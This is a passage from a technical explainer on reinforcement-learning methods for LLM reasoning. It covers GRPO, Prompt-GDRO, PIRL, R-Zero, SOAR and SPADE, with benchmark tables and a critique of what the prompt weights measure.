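Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and one of four answers is correct. The mean is −0.5, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

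If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. GRPO therefore already concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. The four answers are a mix of right and wrong in 88% of cases for a prompt that the model solves half the time, 34% for one that it solves 90% of the time, and 4% for one that it solves 1% of the time.

### Weighting prompts by recent success

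Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, adapt group DRO to this kind of training. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, needs no group labels because it sorts prompts by the model's recent pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct. Bin 0 holds prompts with an estimated pass@8 below 10%, bin 1 those from 10% to 20%, and so on up to bin 9. A prompt changes bins only when its estimate crosses a boundary by some margin, so that noise doesn't move it back and forth. The estimates are still coarse, since a full run of 1,000 steps visits each of the 14,100 training prompts only about 18 times.

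At each step, the algorithm computes the mean loss $\bar\ell_b$ of the prompts in bin $b$ and uses it to update a smoothed score:

$$S_b\leftarrow 0.88\,S_b+0.12\,\bar\ell_b$$

It then multiplies the advantages of every prompt in the bin by $e^{0.65\,S_b}$, up to a maximum of 15. With scores of 0.2 and 1.2, the multipliers are 1.14 and 2.18, so prompts in the second bin count almost twice as much. Unlike group DRO's weights, these multipliers depend on a recent average of the losses and stabilize if the losses do.

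In a small study by Panaganti and colleagues on MATH, a collection of competition problems, single-attempt accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for a version of group DRO that used the dataset's own classes, and 39.6% for Prompt-GDRO. The class-based adversary concentrated its weights on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO kept its weights spread over about 24.

The main experiments trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, on mathematics problems. They also tested a separate method, Rollout-GDRO, which varies the number of answers per prompt instead of the weights. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, is the furthest of the benchmarks from the training data:

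| Model | Pass@8: GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO | GPQA: GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% | 26.4% | 29.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% | 35.5% | 40.9% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 43.3% |

On GPQA, Prompt-GDRO scored 2.9, 5.3 and 1.6 points higher than GRPO. This is some evidence of better performance under shift, although the smallest model stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. All the figures come from each run's peak checkpoint, which tends to exaggerate performance because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. They are also averages, so they don't show whether the hardest prompts improved most. Panaganti and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test distribution shift systematically.

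The comparison with GRPO also leaves out the untrained model, which can matter when a test allows many attempts. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCo* that GRPO concentrates on answers the model already favoured. On five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO lowered the share of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved within 64 attempts from 59.7% to 46.2%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share barely changed, from 68.4% to 69.0%.

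### What the prompt weights measure

It is doubtful that Prompt-GDRO's adversary responds to difficulty at all. The loss it uses is the quantity that GRPO minimises, which for answer $j$ with $L_j$ tokens is

$$\ell_j=-\frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{t=1}^{L_j}\min\big(\rho_{j,t}A_j,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{j,t})A_j\big)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The ratio $\rho_{j,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clipping keeps large changes in this ratio from lowering the loss further. The last term penalises the model for moving away from its original version, with $\beta=0.001$. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the first term is $-A_j$. GRPO's advantages average zero for each prompt, however many times the model solved it. The mean loss is therefore $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ for every prompt, and a bin gets more weight if the model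 has moved further from its original version on its prompts.

That effect would be tiny, since a divergence of 1 gives a loss of 0.001 and a multiplier of 1.0007. The settings that Panaganti and colleagues list also divide each bin's loss by its share of the batch, to keep common bins from outweighing rare ones. If every bin had a divergence of 1, a bin with 1% of the prompts would then have a score of 0.1 and a multiplier of 1.07, while a bin with half of them would have a multiplier of about 1.001. The adversary would then favour rare bins whether or not they were hard.

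Further updates on the same batch make the ratios differ from 1, and the first term no longer averages zero. If training has made the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, the loss becomes negative. The adversary would then give less weight to bins where the latest updates had worked well. This signal could be useful, but it measures recent progress on a batch rather than how often the model fails.

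The theoretical appendix doesn't resolve the problem, because its results on Prompt-GDRO assume that the bin losses have the required properties. A footnote allows the negative expected reward as the loss, which would measure failure directly. An adversary with that loss would give the most weight to bin 0, but the reported weights concentrate on bins 6 to 8. Prompts in those bins have a pass@8 between 60% and 90%, so a single attempt succeeds only about 11% to 25% of the time if attempts are independent. Such prompts often give GRPO a mixture of right and wrong answers, while most prompts in bin 0 give only wrong ones. When every answer is wrong, the advantages are zero and multiplying them by 15 has no effect, so even an adversary that correctly identified these prompts as the hardest couldn't make the model learn from them.

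The approximation to the worst bin is also loose. With ten bins and a sharpness of 0.65, the soft maximum can exceed the highest loss by up to $\log 10/0.65\approx 3.5$, while the rewards of a right and a wrong answer differ by only 2. The benchmark gains may be real, but they are weak evidence for worst-case training. Shuffling the weights among the bins would test whether it matters which prompts get which weights.

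Giving a hard prompt more attempts can help where giving it more weight can't. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 19% with four attempts and 46% with twelve. Rollout-GDRO allows between 2 and 12 attempts per prompt, with an average of 4. Panaganti and colleagues show that the noise in the gradient is lowest when the number of attempts is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$, where $v_b$ is the variance of the gradient in bin $b$. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, the best allocation is 2 and 6 attempts, which gives an average variance of 1, compared with 1.25 for 4 attempts each. The method they ran in their experiments uses the same doubtful loss as Prompt-GDRO, but its allocations lowered an estimate of the noise by 23% to 37%.

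### Perturbing the wording of a prompt

Reweighting can't prepare a model for a new way of asking the same question. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about images often lost accuracy when the same question came in a different template.

Their method, PIRL, uses an adversary that perturbs the numerical representation of the prompt within a small radius, much as PGD perturbs an image. It penalizes changes in the model's output under the perturbation. PIRL also changes the reward. The usual checker gives zero both for a wrong answer and for a correct answer in the wrong format, so the model can't learn the difference from the reward. PIRL gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 if it finds no answer in the required format, plus a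 small bonus for similarity in meaning.

Each cell shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the standard template and then with altered ones:

| Test | Distribution | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, several templates | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMK12 (school subjects) | Training | 53.1 / 54.1 | 54.9 / 54.1 | 54.9 / 54.0 | 55.3 / 55.7 |
| RAD (radiology) | Training | 64.7 / 66.3 | 73.5 / 71.2 | 71.0 / 69.7 | 72.6 / 73.4 |
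| Path (pathology) | Training | 43.0 / 42.4 | 48.1 / 41.4 | 45.8 / 43.2 | 49.3 / 48.5 |
| OlympiadBench physics | New | 8.5 / 7.2 | 7.5 / 5.9 | 7.8 / 7.6 | 9.6 / 10.7 |
| GMAI (medical images) | New | 44.8 / 42.4 | 42.1 / 39.7 | 42.2 / 40.9 | 44.8 / 42.1 |
| DocVQA (documents) | New | 66.8 / 67.2 | 69.1 / 66.7 | 68.9 / 68.0 | 69.5 / 69.7 |

After GRPO training, the model answered pathology questions well in the standard template but did worse than the untrained model when the template was altered. GRPO also lowered accuracy on two of the three new datasets in the standard template, while PIRL matched or beat the untrained model on all three. On average across the datasets, including MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, altered templates lowered accuracy by 2.9 points for GRPO and 0.1 points for PIRL.

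Much of this improvement doesn't need an adversary. Training GRPO on the same five templates that PIRL uses cut the average loss to 1.1 points. Tang and colleagues say their ablation doesn't show that either the adversary or the new reward is necessary once training uses several templates. A perturbed representation may not correspond to any possible sentence, so robustness to it doesn't guarantee robustness to real rewordings. On GMAI, PIRL lost 2.7 points under altered templates, slightly more than GRPO.

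### Problems on which the solver is uncertain

None of these methods helps with problems the model never solves, because it produces no correct answers to reinforce. Easier problems of a similar kind might get training started, and a language model can write them. But the model writing the problems needs a reward that leads it to write useful ones, and someone or something has to supply the answers.

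R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from two copies of one model. One copy writes problems and the other solves them. There is no answer key, so the solver's most common answer becomes the label. If a share $p$ of the solver's answers agree with that label, the core of the writer's reward is

$$1-2\,\big|p-\tfrac12\big|$$

This score is highest when half the answers agree and zero when they all do. It peaks at the same point as learnability, the $p(1-p)$ score used for mazes, but here $p$ is the share of answers that agree rather than the success rate. As the problems became harder over three rounds, label accuracy, checked against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% to 63%.

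The reward contributes to this decline. The majority answer is reliable when the solver is right on most attempts, but the writer gets a higher reward for problems on which the majority is slim. An ambiguous question can also split the answers evenly, and it then gets the same reward as a difficult question with a clear answer. When a label is wrong, GRPO raises the probability of the wrong answer, which does more harm than wasting a training example.

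### Rewarding the writer for measured improvement

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) reward the writer for the solver's measured improvement on real problems. Their system, SOAR, starts with problems that Llama-3.2-3B failed in all 128 attempts: 719 from MATH, 1,428 from the competition collection HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

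The writer and the solver are copies of the same model, and the writer never sees the hard problems. Each round has four steps:

1. The writer produces several sets of 64 problems with answers.
2. For each set, four copies of the solver train on it for ten steps.
3. The writer's reward for the set is the solver's average gain in accuracy on 64 hard problems from the training half.
4. The solver returns to its earlier state, unless recent rewards have averaged more than 0.01. In that case, a solver trained on the best set becomes the new starting point.

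If the solver gets one of the 64 hard problems right before training on a set and three right afterwards, the reward is $2/64$, or about 0.03. The threshold of 0.01 is less than one additional problem in 64, which is why averaging over four copies matters.

This writer is no longer an adversary in the usual sense, because its reward rises when the solver improves. An impossible or ambiguous problem brings no reward unless practising on it helps the solver with real problems, so the method needs no estimate of irreducible loss. It does need real problems with trustworthy answers, and it prepares the solver for problems like those rather than for a set of possible shifts.

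For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained another writer with a reward based only on difficulty. If the solver succeeds at a rate $s$ on a problem, the reward is $1-s$, or zero if it never succeeds. This resembles the maze regret estimates that ignore levels the learner has never solved. But here the writer also supplies the answer key, which may be wrong. If one of the solver's 32 answers matches a wrong key by chance, the reward is 0.97.

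They then trained new solvers on the hard problems together with 128 problems from each source. The table gives the share of held-out hard problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts:

| Additional training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| From the writer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| From the writer rewarded for improvement | 19.1% | 11.2% | 9.0% or 11.1% |
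| Real MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |

On OlympiadBench, the first figure is for a writer trained with rewards from MATH, and the second is for one trained with rewards from HARP. Neither writer received any reward from OlympiadBench, so this tests transfer to new problems. The writer trained with rewards from MATH did no better there than the one rewarded for difficulty, and real MATH problems were clearly better than either writer's.

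More computation alone didn't explain the gain on MATH, since quadrupling the attempts per hard problem without new problems reached only 12.4%. The difference between the two rewards is less certain. On MATH, the standard deviation across runs was 3.7 points for the improvement reward and 7.5 for the difficulty reward. One of the three writers rewarded for difficulty produced problems that led to little or no progress on any dataset, while the other two sometimes did very well. Untrained writers could also produce useful problems, but less reliably.

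The difficulty reward also made the problems much less varied. Among 128 problems, the effective number of distinct topics was 34.9 for the untrained model, 32.0 and 34.7 for the writers rewarded for improvement, and 10.8 for those rewarded for difficulty.

Correct answers mattered less than R-Zero's falling label accuracy would suggest. Sundaram and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge and estimated that 63% of the problems that had led to a new starting point for the solver were well posed, but only 33% had a fully correct solution. The writers rewarded for difficulty gave correct solutions 55% of the time, yet their problems helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a coherent question matters more than a correct answer when a model is stuck. This may not apply to a model that already solves most of its problems, since wrong labels could undo what it has learned.

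All these results come from one 3-billion-parameter model, and the trained solvers still rarely succeeded on the first try. On MATH, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 0.5% to 1.6%. SOAR tests sets of problems by training on them, which takes a lot of compute even when each test lasts only ten steps. Each run took 32 GPUs for about 48 to 60 hours, and the final collections contained at most 256 problems.

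### Programs as training environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret by comparing a solver's scores with and without a hint, which requires extra attempts but no additional training runs. One model both writes and solves the tasks. Each task is a Python program that can respond to a series of actions, such as a deduction game or a simulated database with tools for editing it. When the model writes a task, it also writes a hint, which may explain the main idea but must not give away the exact answer. The estimated regret is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. The solver with the hint corresponds to PAIRED's antagonist.

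As in the mazes, regret is low both for tasks the solver has mastered and for impossible ones. But high regret doesn't always mean that the solver can learn the task, which was also the problem with the two T-shaped mazes. If success depends on a hidden coin toss and the hint reveals the result, the hint raises the score from 50% to 100%, but practice without the hint doesn't improve it.

The reward used in training gives regret, with negative values set to zero, a weight of only 0.4. The other 0.6 is for difficulty, measured by the solver's success rate without the hint. The difficulty part is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60% and declines outside that range. Suppose both parts run from 0 to 1 and the difficulty part reaches zero at a success rate of zero. A task that the solver always fails without the hint and always solves with it would then receive 0.4. A task on which the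 hint raises success from 50% to 90% would receive $0.4\times0.4+0.6=0.76$, although its regret is much lower. The coin toss with a revealing hint would receive 0.8, so the rule against giving away answers matters.

Liu and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters on tasks that the models wrote as games, then tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. None of the benchmarks appeared in training. The comparison methods used fixed collections of tasks, either written in advance by the same model or taken from RLVE, a set of 400 hand-engineered environments with adjustable difficulty. The average scores were:

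| Model | Untrained | Fixed tasks by the same model | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

This is better evidence about performance on new kinds of task than a test on more problems from the training source would be. The largest gains were on procedurally generated reasoning puzzles, which are the tasks most similar to the games. The 30-billion-parameter model gained only about 1 point on competition mathematics, compared with 5.4 points on GPQA. RLVE did better than SPADE in mathematics on the two smaller models.

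In a second experiment, the model wrote tasks that required using tools. The largest model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 62.0 to 75.9. Scores on two other tool-use benchmarks rose by 5.7 and 3.6 points. The model writing the tasks was shown no benchmark tasks, but it was told to write the same general kind of task, so the distribution shift was smaller than the one from games to science questions.

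The writer also depends on outside material. In every round, it receives passages from a collection of 15,000 documents, along with earlier tasks that had high regret. Without the documents, the tasks became nearly identical, and their diversity score, which is at most 1, fell from 0.68 to 0.04. With the documents, diversity was still 0.70 when the writer was neither trained nor given earlier tasks. The variety therefore comes from the documents, while training and the earlier tasks help keep the difficulty suitable. Late in training, the solver succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time on only about a third of the new tasks, so most were still too easy or too hard.
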